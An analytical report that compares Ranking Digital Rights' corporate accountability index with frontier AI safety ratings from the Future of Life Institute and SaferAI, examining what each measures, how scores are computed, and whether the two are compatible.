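# Whether Digital-Rights Indices and AI Safety Ratings Measure Compatible Things

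## The two kinds of scorecard and what it would mean for them to be compatible

Digital-rights indices and frontier safety ratings are two kinds of public scorecard for technology companies. A digital-rights index grades how far a company's published policies respect its users' privacy and freedom of expression. A frontier safety rating grades how a developer of the most capable AI models identifies and manages severe risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Non-profit organisations publish the main examples of both kinds, neither kind has legal force, and a few companies, including Google and Meta, appear on both. Whether the two kinds are compatible depends on what each one measures and on which of at least four meanings of "compatible" is intended.

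### Where the scorecards come from

Internet freedom rankings mostly assessed countries at first and added companies later. *The politics of internet freedom rankings* (Lokot and Wijermars, 2023) lists more than 15 projects that tracked internet freedom between 2002 and 2020, and identifies seven that scored or labelled their subjects. Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom group, began naming "Enemies of the Internet" in 2005 with a list of countries, and the American non-profit Freedom House began scoring countries on internet freedom in 2009. The 2013 "Enemies" list included five corporations alongside five countries, and in 2015 Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) published an index that covered only companies.

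Rebecca MacKinnon, who had written a book on corporate and state power over the internet, founded RDR in 2013. *Ranking Digital Rights* (Maréchal, 2015) explains that the project was a response to a small number of firms taking over the gatekeeping that newspapers and broadcasters used to do, under managers whose training had not prepared them for the job. RDR based its standard for these firms on human-rights law. In 2011, after an attempt at a binding treaty had failed, the UN Human Rights Council unanimously approved the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states must protect people from abuses by businesses, businesses must respect human rights, and victims must have access to a remedy. The duty on businesses was new, because until then a company could say that responsibility lay with the government of whatever country it was operating in. RDR turned that duty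 into questions specific enough to score.

Digital-rights indices had some existing material to draw on. Google began publishing counts of government demands in 2010, and other platforms followed with transparency reports, many of them after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. The *2015 Corporate Accountability Index* (2015) from Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) used 31 indicators to assess 16 internet and telecommunications companies. RDR said the index was for human-rights advocates, policymakers, responsible investors and the companies themselves. According to Maréchal, publishing the scores was supposed to embarrass companies into improving before the next edition, move users and investors towards the better ones, and show lawmakers which of their own laws kept a national champion's score down. Lokot and Wijermars note that RDR acts more as an adviser to companies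 than as a judge, because it tells them how to do better.

RDR joined the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on social and environmental goals, in January 2024. It left in April 2026, according to Altiorem's *Ranking Digital Rights*, a profile in an online library on responsible investment. RDR now covers platforms and telecoms in separate editions. The Big Tech Edition of April 2025 is the one relevant to AI developers. It scores 14 companies on more than 300 aspects of policy, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025). The edition launched in June 2026 covers 12 telecommunications companies (Ranking Digital Rights, 2026).

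Frontier safety ratings are nearly a decade younger, and they began after AI companies had made public promises about safety. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models for security risks before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades these frameworks, giving each a percentage score against 65 weighted criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, assesses more than the frameworks. Its first index, in November 2024, covered six companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts gave letter grades to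 nine companies based on evidence gathered under 37 indicators, and the institute listed recommended changes for each company.

RDR can appeal to a text that a UN body adopted without dissent. Safety raters have no text of similar standing that defines adequate control of catastrophic risk, so they rely on expert judgement and, in part, on the companies' own pledges, which change. In the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they came close to their red lines.

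### Constructs, indicators and validity

Respect for rights and control of catastrophic risk are what social scientists call constructs, qualities that nobody can observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains that researchers have to infer a construct from observable things that they think go with it. Socioeconomic status, for example, can't be measured directly as height can, so researchers infer it from income, education and occupation. Each of these is misleading in some cases. A wealthy artist with a small income would be ranked too low if income were the only measure. In a scorecard, the observable things are the indicators, the individual questions that earn points. Validity is the extent to which the resulting score captures the construct, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as always a matter of degree.

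A company's score can change because the indicators changed, even if the company's conduct did not. RDR went from 35 indicators in 2019 to 58 in 2020, adding questions about algorithms and targeted advertising. Lokot and Wijermars quote RDR's explanation that the new method caused large drops in most companies' scores. RDR had widened its working definition of respect for users' rights, and that respect had presumably not collapsed within a year.

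The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out two classic tests of validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Measures of the same thing should agree even when researchers obtain them by different methods (convergent validity), and measures of different things should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). Jacobs and Wallach state the second test more exactly, saying that two measures should correlate only as much as the constructs themselves do. If well-run companies tend to be good both at handling user data and at testing models, then a valid rights index and a valid safety rating should agree to some extent.

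Two sets of scores can also agree because they were produced by the same method. One case in Campbell and Fiske uses 1934 data on schoolchildren, whose classmates rated them on several traits that a word-association test also scored. The classmates' ratings of courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the test's scores for courtesy (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation). The classmates seem mostly to have been reporting whether they liked the child, or something close to that. The same could happen with technology scorecards. If two publishers both give credit for long and well-organised policy documents, companies with large policy departments will do well on both lists, whatever they do about rights or risk.

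Jacobs and Wallach give a more serious example, the statistical tools that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Tools that count arrests as crimes will probably agree with one another, and that agreement could falsely reassure a court. The tools share an error, because police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones.

### Four meanings of "compatible"

Someone who asks whether digital-rights indices and frontier safety ratings are compatible could be asking any of these questions.

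1. Do they measure the same construct? If they do, they are like two thermometers in one room, and a lasting gap between them means that at least one is off.
2. Do they rest on the same kind of evidence? A published policy, a promise about the future, a company's answers to a survey and a laboratory test of a model are different sorts of evidence, and a company may look good on one sort and poor on another.
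3. Do they ever reward opposite behaviour? If so, a company cannot improve on one without slipping on the other, at least for the practice in question.
4. Can their scores be added up? A common scale is the easy part. Adding also implies that a gain on one side makes good a loss on the other, at some fixed rate that somebody has to defend.

Two scorecards can be compatible in the evidence they use but not in how they score it. Suppose two guides rate apartment buildings, each with ten outside doors. The fire guide awards a point for every door that people inside can open without a key. The burglary guide awards a point for every door that needs a key even from the inside, so that a thief who climbed in through a window can't carry things out through the door. One inspector fills in both guides from the same visit. Each door earns a point in exactly one guide, so the two scores add up to ten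 for every building, and the total can't be used to compare buildings.

If the burglary guide counted window locks instead, the conflict would disappear and the total would begin to vary. But the guides would still measure different things, and somebody would still have to decide how many window locks make up for a blocked fire exit. The example also suggests checking the indicators when two scorecards conflict. Fire safety and security against burglars are compatible aims, and the conflict came from the choice of indicator. Other scorecards may conflict because their aims do.

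### The disagreement among sustainability ratings

The best-studied parallel comes from finance. Specialised agencies sell investors ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records, and the agencies disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies on the 924 firms that all six had rated in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Agreement was weakest on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30. A firm in one agency's top tenth could be rated below average by another.

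Credit ratings from different agencies, by comparison, correlate at 99 per cent. Berg and colleagues attribute the difference partly to more mature financial reporting and partly to a clear target, since creditworthiness is roughly the probability that a borrower will default. A borrower eventually pays or fails to pay, which gives raters an outcome to check their ratings against. ESG performance has no comparable outcome, and neither, so far, does a company's control of catastrophic risk, because the catastrophe has not happened.

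The study separates three sources of disagreement:

- Scope: the agencies look at different attributes. One counts lobbying and another ignores it.
- Measurement: they look at the same attribute through different indicators. One judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of labour cases in court.
- Weight: they differ over how much each attribute should count.

To estimate the share of each, the researchers sorted all 709 indicators that the six agencies used into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then ran regressions to recover the weight that each agency in effect gave to each category. A simple weighted sum reproduced the original ratings well, accounting for between 79 and 99 per cent of the variation, depending on the agency. For any two agencies they could then write

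difference between the ratings = scope part + measurement part + weight part

where the scope part comes from categories that only one agency covers, the measurement part from shared categories with the weights held equal, and the weight part is what remains. Averaged over all fifteen pairs, measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, scope for 38 per cent and weight for 6 per cent.

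Individual pairs of ratings can differ widely from the averages. Between KLD and MSCI, two ratings that by then belonged to the same firm and probably drew on much the same data, scope accounted for 81 per cent of the disagreement and measurement for 17. The split also depends on method. When Berg and colleagues repeated the exercise with a regression-based decomposition, scope mattered as much as measurement, while weight stayed minor. The finding that weights matter little is therefore more robust than the finding that measurement matters more than scope. The split also depends on a judgement about which indicators concern the same attribute. Had the researchers matched only strictly identical indicators, they would have found no common ground, and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. Anyone comparing a digital-rights index with a safety rating has to make the same kind of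 judgement, for example about whether a policy on government demands for user data and a policy on military use of a model belong under one heading.

Some of the measurement gap was systematic. As with the schoolchildren, an agency that rated a firm highly in one category tended to rate it highly in the others. This "rater effect" explained about 15 per cent of the variation in category scores, even after the researchers had allowed for the firm and the category.

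The percentages will not carry over to technology scorecards. The ESG agencies all set out to rate something with the same name, but RDR and the Future of Life Institute do not, so differences in scope probably matter more. The two also cover too few of the same companies for anyone to repeat the regressions. The average correlation is more useful as a benchmark. If ratings from agencies that share a target correlate at only 0.54, then a weak correlation between a rights index and a safety rating does not prove that they measure different constructs, because noisy measures of a single construct could also produce it. Shared methods and raters' general impressions of a company can produce a strong correlation, so that would not prove that the two measure the same construct.

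Scores that disagree can still be useful. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) still found a signal in ESG ratings, particularly in how they relate to stock returns. They also opposed making the agencies adopt one standard, arguing that this would freeze an imperfect measure that firms could then learn to manipulate. Their objection applies to any plan for a single official technology score.

### What a reader might expect

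Three answers are plausible before a close look at the scorecards. The first is that both measure the same thing, a general habit of responsibility that shows in how a company treats its users and handles dangerous technology. If so, the two rankings should roughly agree, and a company that ranks high on one and low on the other would need explaining.

One could just as naturally expect the two kinds of scorecard to be unrelated. How a platform handles a user's appeal against a ban seems to have little to do with whether its language model could help a terrorist. An average of the two scores would provide little information.

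The two scorecards may instead be complementary, each recording a part of corporate conduct that the other leaves out, so a reader learns more from using both. This is the most attractive answer, but it has the strictest requirements. The scorecards have to measure different things, each has to do so reasonably well, and neither can regularly penalise what the other rewards. Rankings alone cannot show whether the last condition is met, because two sets of scores may be uncorrelated across companies and still place opposite demands on a particular company.

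## How a digital-rights index scores a company

A company's score in the RDR Index is an average of averages. It is based on more than 300 narrow questions about what the company has published, and each answer earns 100, 50 or 0 points. Because of the averaging, two neglected messaging apps can halve a company's result on an indicator where its main products do very well, which a reader would not guess from the final percentage.

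### From one question to a percentage

Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Indicators* (2020) sets out the 58 indicators that RDR still uses. Eleven concern a company's governance, including board oversight, staff training and assessments of how its products affect human rights. Another 24 concern freedom of expression and information, and 23 concern privacy. Two of the 24 apply only to telecommunications companies, so RDR can score a platform on at most 56 indicators.

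Each indicator breaks down into elements, which are questions that a researcher can answer by reading the company's public documents. There are five possible answers, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards*:

- Yes (100 points): the disclosure meets the requirement.
- Partial (50 points): it meets some of the requirement, or is not comprehensive enough.
- No (0 points): the company has published something on the subject, but it does not tell users what the element asks for.
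- No disclosure found (0 points): the researchers found nothing.
- Not applicable: the element drops out of the average.

The score then builds up in three steps:

service's score on an indicator = average of its applicable elements

company's score on the indicator = average of its services

company's total = average of its applicable indicators

Every service has the same weight, regardless of how many users it has or whether it is about to close. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) states this rule for the latest edition in *Telecommunications companies* (2026), and the 2025 figures for platforms are consistent with it.

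RDR does not weight the three categories. Expression and privacy make up about 80 per cent of a platform's total because RDR wrote more indicators for them. An indicator with one element also counts as much as an indicator with eleven. The indicator on identity checks asks only whether users must prove who they are with a government document or something similar, and it is worth about 1.8 percentage points of the total for a platform scored on all 56 indicators. A single element of the appeals indicator, which has eleven, is worth about 0.16 points, so a company that wanted a better score for little effort would start with the short indicators.

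### What RDR asks about bans, government demands and appeals

Eleven indicators deal directly with how a company enforces its rules, responds to governments and treats users who object. Together they have 79 elements and make up about a fifth of a platform's total. The requirements below are condensed from Ranking Digital Rights' *Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2020). G stands for governance, F for freedom of expression and P for privacy.

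| Indicator | Elements | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| F3a. Enforcing the rules: process | 7 | What the company forbids, why it may restrict an account, how it finds violations, and whether governments or private bodies get priority when they flag content |
| F4a. Content restricted: data | 6 | Totals, with breakdowns by rule, format and method of detection, at least four times a year |
| F4b. Accounts restricted: data | 5 | The same for accounts, without the breakdown by format |
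| F5a. Government demands to restrict content or accounts: process | 7 | How the company handles demands, on what legal basis it complies, and a commitment to push back |
| F6. Government demands to restrict content or accounts: data | 10 | Numbers by country, legal authority and subject, and how many demands the company complied with |
| F8. Notice of restrictions | 4 | Notice to the person who posted, to people trying to view the content, and to owners of restricted accounts |
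| P10a. Government demands for user data: process | 7 | The same points as F5a |
| P11a. Government demands for user data: data | 10 | Numbers by country and type of demand, and how many the company complied with |
| P12. Notice of demands for user data | 3 | Notice to users when a government or private party asks for their data, and the exceptions |
| G6a. Remedy | 9 | A way to complain about harm to expression or privacy, with procedures, timeframes and evidence of results |
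| G6b. Appeals | 11 | How to appeal, who reviews the appeal, how long it takes, and evidence that the company handles appeals |

RDR's broad definition of "government demands" includes police orders, court orders and civil cases that reach the company through a court. Copyright takedown requests under American law and requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten" fall under separate indicators for private requests. F6 also has an element for unofficial pressure, such as officials reporting posts through the flagging tool meant for ordinary users. A company earns credit on that element by publishing how many such requests it knowingly received.

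The appeals indicator is the most detailed of the eleven. For full credit, a company must state that it notifies users of moderation decisions and how soon it does so. It must explain in which cases it does not allow appeals, how it reviews them, how long reviews take, and how it uses automation in the process. It must also disclose that someone who had no part in the original decision reviews each appeal. Finally, it must let users submit further information, give them reasons for the outcome, and publish evidence that it deals with appeals.

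A company can lose points for obeying the law. Some laws, for example, forbid companies to publish exact counts of government demands and allow only ranges. Ranking Digital Rights notes such cases but still withholds the credit, reasoning that the law keeps the company from meeting best practice and that the company should lobby to change it. The score therefore reflects both the company and the laws it operates under, so two companies equally willing to disclose can score differently.

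### One indicator, scored for Meta

The scores for F5a, which covers the process for handling government demands to restrict content or accounts, show how the averaging works. RDR assessed four Meta services in 2025. Facebook and Instagram received identical answers, and so did WhatsApp and Messenger.

| Element of F5a | Facebook, Instagram | WhatsApp, Messenger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process for demands that do not come from a court | 100 | 0 |
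| 2. Process for court orders | 100 | 0 |
| 3. Process for demands from foreign jurisdictions | 100 | 0 |
| 4. Legal basis for complying | 50 | 0 |
| 5. Due diligence on demands before responding | 100 | 0 |
| 6. Commitment to push back on inappropriate or overbroad demands | 100 | 0 |
| 7. Guidance or examples of the process at work | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 92.9 | 0 |

Ranking Digital Rights' *F5a. Process for responding to government demands to restrict content or accounts* gives Meta a score of (92.9 + 92.9 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 46. The zeros are for WhatsApp and Messenger, and they count toward the average even though the page prints "NA" as the average of any service with seven zeros. Without those two services, Meta would have scored 93.

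Microsoft's score of 54 shows how a zero differs from a "not applicable". RDR treats email as outside this indicator, so Outlook doesn't affect the score. Skype counts as a zero, although Microsoft had already announced that it would close the service in May 2025. Without Skype, Microsoft would have scored 71.

Other companies' messaging apps have earned credit on the same indicator, which suggests it is fair to apply it to them. Apple's iMessage scored 100 and South Korea's KakaoTalk scored 64. Meta has known about the gap since at least 2022, when the digital-rights group Access Now, working with RDR, wrote to companies about their scores and pressed Meta on censorship demands aimed at WhatsApp and Messenger in particular. Several companies answered, but only Meta questioned RDR's standards and findings, according to RDR's public response, *RDR affirms Meta can do better if they try* (Rydzak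 and Ucciferri, 2022). WhatsApp and Messenger still scored zero in 2025.

The gap has little effect on Meta's total. If Meta raised both apps to Facebook's level, its score on the indicator would double, but its total would rise by only about 0.8 of a percentage point.

### How the researchers reach a score

RDR's research has seven steps. One team collects a company's documents, in the language of its home market, and gives a provisional answer for each element. A second team checks those answers, and RDR's staff settle any differences. The staff then compare each indicator across all companies to make sure they have judged them consistently. They send each company its provisional results and invite comments. After deciding which comments justify a change, they repeat the comparison across companies and calculate the final scores.

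A company can respond to the findings of Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) with written comments and further documents, and RDR often holds calls with companies to discuss the findings. But RDR changes a score only if the company can point to a public document that supports the change, even if its private explanation is convincing.

A company can't raise its score by publishing a better policy after seeing the draft results, because each edition has a cut-off date that Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) announces well in advance. For the 2025 edition, the cut-off was in August 2024. X, which had published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, released one in September 2024, too late to count, as RDR's *Score changes since 2022* (2025) explains in a footnote. The rule treats companies equally, but it also means that the scores described policies as they stood about eight months before publication.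 By late 2026, they describe policies from more than two years ago.

When a company's policies differ by country, RDR scores only the one for its home market. Meta's privacy score therefore reflects its policy for American users, and users elsewhere may have more or less protection.

### The same questions since 2020

The indicators date from June 2020, when Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) finished revising them. The revision took about a year and a half, and more than 90 experts commented on the draft indicators. The 2025 edition used the same indicators and method as the 2022 edition, but RDR added ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dropped Yahoo, and reassessed a few elements. To compare the two years fairly, it also re-evaluated some of the 2022 answers under its refined criteria, so the published changes in score should reflect changes in companies' policies. The 2026 telecoms edition introduced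 no new set of indicators. RDR's *Signal vs Noise*, an analysis of the 2026 results, counts 36 elements in 10 indicators on algorithmic systems, a subject that RDR has tracked for six years.

The age of RDR's questions about "algorithmic systems" affects any comparison with AI safety ratings, because RDR wrote them with feeds, advertising and content moderation in mind. The term is broad enough to include machine learning, and RDR asks, for instance, whether users can control how a company uses their information to develop such systems. But the 43 services in the 2025 edition include no chatbots such as Gemini, only the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Alphabet's RDR score therefore describes the company behind Search and YouTube, while a safety rating of Google DeepMind describes a developer of frontier models.

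RDR has changed its institutional home more often than its questions. It developed the first method with the University of Pennsylvania, and worked on the pilot study and the first index with Sustainalytics, which sells ESG research to investors. It then operated within New America, an American think tank, before joining the World Benchmarking Alliance. Because of that move, RDR dropped Yahoo, which had done comparatively well in earlier editions but did not fit the Alliance's selection criteria because it was owned by private equity, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025).

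Since Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) left the Alliance, the design non-profit Superbloom has been its fiscal sponsor, and the International Corporate Accountability Roundtable helps lead its main research. *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, RDR's announcement of its independence, describes pressure on groups like RDR to lower their standards or take corporate money. RDR also plans shorter investigations that go beyond privacy and freedom of expression, and a programme on companies that sell generative AI. If RDR adds this work to the index, later scores may measure something broader than the 2025 scores do.

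### Why score disclosure at all

RDR's researchers rely on what a company publishes because they cannot observe its moderation decisions or read its correspondence with the police. Unlike most other kinds of evidence about a large company, these documents are open to everyone, so anyone who doubts a score can use them to answer the same elements. A company that disputes a score also has to argue from a document.

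The UN Guiding Principles also require disclosure. Principle 16 requires companies to state their human-rights commitment publicly, and Principle 31 requires complaint procedures that people can find and predict. A user who cannot learn that an appeal exists does not really have one, so for notice and appeals, an element about disclosure comes close to measuring respect for the right itself.

Disclosure also helps outsiders hold a company accountable. Unless a platform publishes how many posts it removes under each rule, outsiders have little chance of showing that it enforces one rule harshly and ignores another. Without counts of government demands, they can't tell which governments make the most demands or how often the company complies. Ranking Digital Rights calls the publication of enforcement data "an essential first step". It found that half of the companies in its 2025 edition published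 no report on the number and types of government demands for user data, so at least on this subject, disclosure still separates one company from another.

### The well-documented bad practice

A company can score well while treating its users badly if it documents that treatment thoroughly. Under F6, a company earns credit for publishing how many government demands it complied with, whatever the number. A platform that granted every demand and reported each one would outscore a platform that refused most of them and published nothing. Under F3a, a clearly explained rule against criticising the president would earn the same credit as a clearly explained rule against spam.

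In its 2025 edition, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) gave X 100 on indicator F5a, which covers a company's process for responding to government demands to restrict content. X received full credit for a commitment to push back on overbroad demands. RDR also reported that X had complied with a larger share of government demands since Elon Musk bought it. The higher rate does not prove that X gave in to improper demands, because the demands may have changed too, but X would have scored 100 on F5a whether or not it gave in.

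The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved more than any other company in 2025, mainly by disclosing more about governance. All three reported regularly assessing how government regulation affects users' rights. The World Benchmarking Alliance admitted that it was unclear what this meant in practice, since all three disclosed nothing about government demands to restrict content or hand over data. RDR does not expect companies to publish detailed results of such assessments, which may contain sensitive information. A company can therefore earn much of the credit by describing its assessment process without publishing the findings, although RDR reserves some credit for companies that bring in an accredited third party.

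Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) has mostly responded by claiming less for the score. It presents disclosure as a minimum that makes accountability possible, and it comments on practices the score leaves out. For example, it praised Meta for explaining more about its recommendation algorithms but called the purposes for which Meta uses them "a fundamental concern". In its 2026 announcement, RDR describes its role as advancing accountability and rejects "transparency washing", which means helping companies look responsible merely because they publish a lot.

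Some elements are worded to give credit for disclosing what a company does, whatever the practice, while others give credit only for disclosing that it does a particular thing. A platform that openly states that software decides every appeal without human review would earn the credit for explaining the role of automation but lose the credit for human review. The identity-check indicator scores the practice itself. On one governance indicator, RDR also gives full credit only to companies that accept outside accountability, such as independent assessments under a body that the companies do not control by themselves.

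The objection is right about some elements and wrong about others, and it is strongest for elements that score promises. Readers can at least compare published counts from year to year, and X's score fell when it stopped publishing them. But a company gets full marks for promising to resist overbroad demands as soon as it publishes the promise. Low scores can be ambiguous too, as when Amazon scored 0 on F5a because the researchers found nothing, which doesn't show whether Amazon gives in to overbroad demands or fights them.

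### A neighbouring scorecard

Until 2026 RDR was hosted by the World Benchmarking Alliance, which also runs another scorecard of technology companies, the Digital Inclusion Benchmark. The *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) lists twelve indicators. Like RDR, the Alliance assesses each company against a broad aim by scoring it on separate questions. Two of the twelve indicators, on personal data and cybersecurity, clearly overlap with RDR's privacy category, and another concerns ethical AI. Most of the rest deal with topics such as access to technology, digital skills, disability and diversity in research. None of the twelve titles mentions government demands, bans or appeals.

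A company could do well on one of these scorecards and poorly on the other without either publisher being wrong. In ESG ratings, this is called a difference of scope. Scorecards derived from RDR's questions should be easier to compare. RDR says researchers and activists in more than 40 countries have adapted its index to local conditions, though some changed its focus to communities that face severe human-rights risks.

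## How frontier safety ratings score a company

The FLI Index's experts read a file of evidence about each company and weigh it as they see fit, while SaferAI's researchers read only the company's safety framework and score it against a checklist with fixed weights. SaferAI's method is closer to RDR's than to the FLI Index's.

### What the FLI panel reads

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute chose them mainly by their standing in April 2026 on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. The institute also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten. The index is meant to appear twice a year, but in early December 2026 the institute's home page still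 listed the July edition.

The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3, 2026. Most of it came from the companies themselves, in policies, research papers, interviews with executives, and the "system cards" that describe a new model's tests and limitations. The staff also used news reports about practices that companies had not disclosed and results from outside safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

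On April 20 the Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. The survey's introduction gives the number of questions as 34, which matches the total of its four parts, but the institute's description of its method gives 35. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about a company's own use of its models, and nine about safety practices in general. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer.

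RDR gives credit only for what a company has published, so it would not accept a survey answer as evidence. Meta has published only a summary of its whistleblowing policy, in its code of conduct, but it described the policy in the survey. The Future of Life Institute reports that the panel thought the policy reasonable but marked Meta down for suppressing dissent. Under RDR's rule, only the summary would have counted. The institute publishes every survey answer in full after grading, which makes the difference between the two approaches smaller.

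The staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets, one for each of six domains. Each sheet explains what its indicators cover and why they matter, and sets out the facts about the nine companies side by side. It also summarises the relevant Chinese rules, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and new laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Future of Life Institute included the Chinese rules because voluntary pledges are common in America but rarer in China, where draft laws and official standards serve some of the same purposes. The panel can decide how to use this background.

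### How six letters become one score

Each expert gives each company one letter grade per domain rather than grading the separate indicators. A short scale describes each letter. In the Current Harms domain, for example, an A means "no meaningful safety failures" and an F means widespread failures with serious harms uncontrolled. The Future of Life Institute wrote these scales as absolute standards, so all nine companies could fail. Not every expert grades every domain. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

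The table shows Anthropic's result on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Anthropic's grade | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testers, rewards for finding flaws | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, privacy, watermarks, safety incidents, military use | B- | 2.7 |
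| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for keeping control of much more capable systems | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, lobbying | B+ | 3.3 |
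| Average | | | | 2.55 |

Anthropic's published score is 2.66, which is 0.11 above the average of its letter grades because the letters are rounded down. The Future of Life Institute gave 2.66 a C+, although 2.66 is much closer to the value of a B- (2.7) than to that of a C+ (2.3), so a letter's value must be the bottom of a band. A domain graded C+ can score anywhere from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and averaging the letters leaves out anything above 2.3. The published scores of all nine companies exceed their letter averages by between 0.06 and 0.31, as expected if every letter is rounded down. Anthropic's published score was also higher than its letter average in the previous edition, at 2.67 compared with 2.50.

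The grade bands can also make a tiny change in score look meaningful. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index and 2.28 in the July 2026 edition, and its grade fell from C+ to C. The July report also lists the 2.28 inconsistently, as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text. The numerical scores are therefore better for comparing editions.

Averaging the domain scores also gives the indicators implicit weights. The panel has no fixed weights within a domain, but each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. If an expert counted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in Safety Frameworks would be worth about 4 per cent of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing less than 2 per cent.

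### SaferAI's checklist

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. Five of them are also in the FLI Index: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven include Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. Mistral and Z.ai had promised a framework in Seoul but had not published one, so they have no SaferAI score. The FLI panel gave Mistral an F and Z.ai a D- for not publishing one.

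SaferAI's first round of ratings drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes that earlier system, which graded companies out of five. Every company scored well below four, the grade that would count as strong. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for now reading only frameworks. A framework is a continuing commitment, whereas a paper may record something the company did once. Some companies publish far more than others, so counting everything could favour the large ones. System cards also vary so much in depth, even within one company, that they are hard to score consistently.

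The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and the working out of how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it is getting close. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Each criterion can earn one of seven scores:

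- 0%: the framework does not mention it.
- 10%: the framework barely acknowledges it.
- 25%: it is partly there, with few details.
- 50%: there is a structured approach with important gaps.
- 75%: there is substantial detail with minor gaps.
- 90%: the treatment is comprehensive.
- 100%: the treatment is exemplary.

Criteria have different weights within a dimension, but the dimensions count equally:

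overall score = (identification + analysis and evaluation + treatment + governance) ÷ 4

Anthropic's overall score is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or 34 per cent, the highest in the study. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore find the text it was based on, as it can with RDR.

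SaferAI released ratings on these 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The Future of Life Institute lists a further update in July 2026, so the study's figures are no longer SaferAI's latest. The figures for Anthropic are particularly out of date because Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of its framework, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

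### One criterion: how much risk is too much

A risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework clearly states one for every kind of risk it covers (criterion 2.1.1.1). The company may express it in numbers, such as a count of deaths for biological weapons and a sum of money for cyberattacks, or in words, such as a scenario it will not allow.

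Suppose a company promised in its framework to keep the risk from cyberattacks "at an acceptable level". This would probably score about 10 per cent, because it shows some awareness that a limit is needed but doesn't say what the limit is. If the company instead promised not to release a model that could guide an untrained person through shutting down a regional power grid, it would have set a limit in words. To do well on the criterion, it would still need limits for biological weapons and loss of control, because the criterion requires a tolerance for all risks.

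No company came close to doing well. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerances, which Stelling and colleagues attribute to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions attached. OpenAI does define "severe harm" in numbers, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But the definition leaves out how large a chance of such harm OpenAI would accept.

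The wording of a promise affects a company's score throughout the rating. A company that says it "will" pause development when a model crosses a threshold scores higher than one that says it "may consider" pausing. Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arises, and that outsiders can't do this if the company can back out of its promises. They make an exception on some criteria for companies that submit to outside audits, since an auditor can check what a company does even if its public wording is loose.

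### The peer ceiling

The median company in the study scored 18 per cent. To find out how much better a company could do using only what the twelve companies had already written, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any of them had earned on each criterion and combined those scores using the normal weights. The result, which they call the peer ceiling, was 54 per cent.

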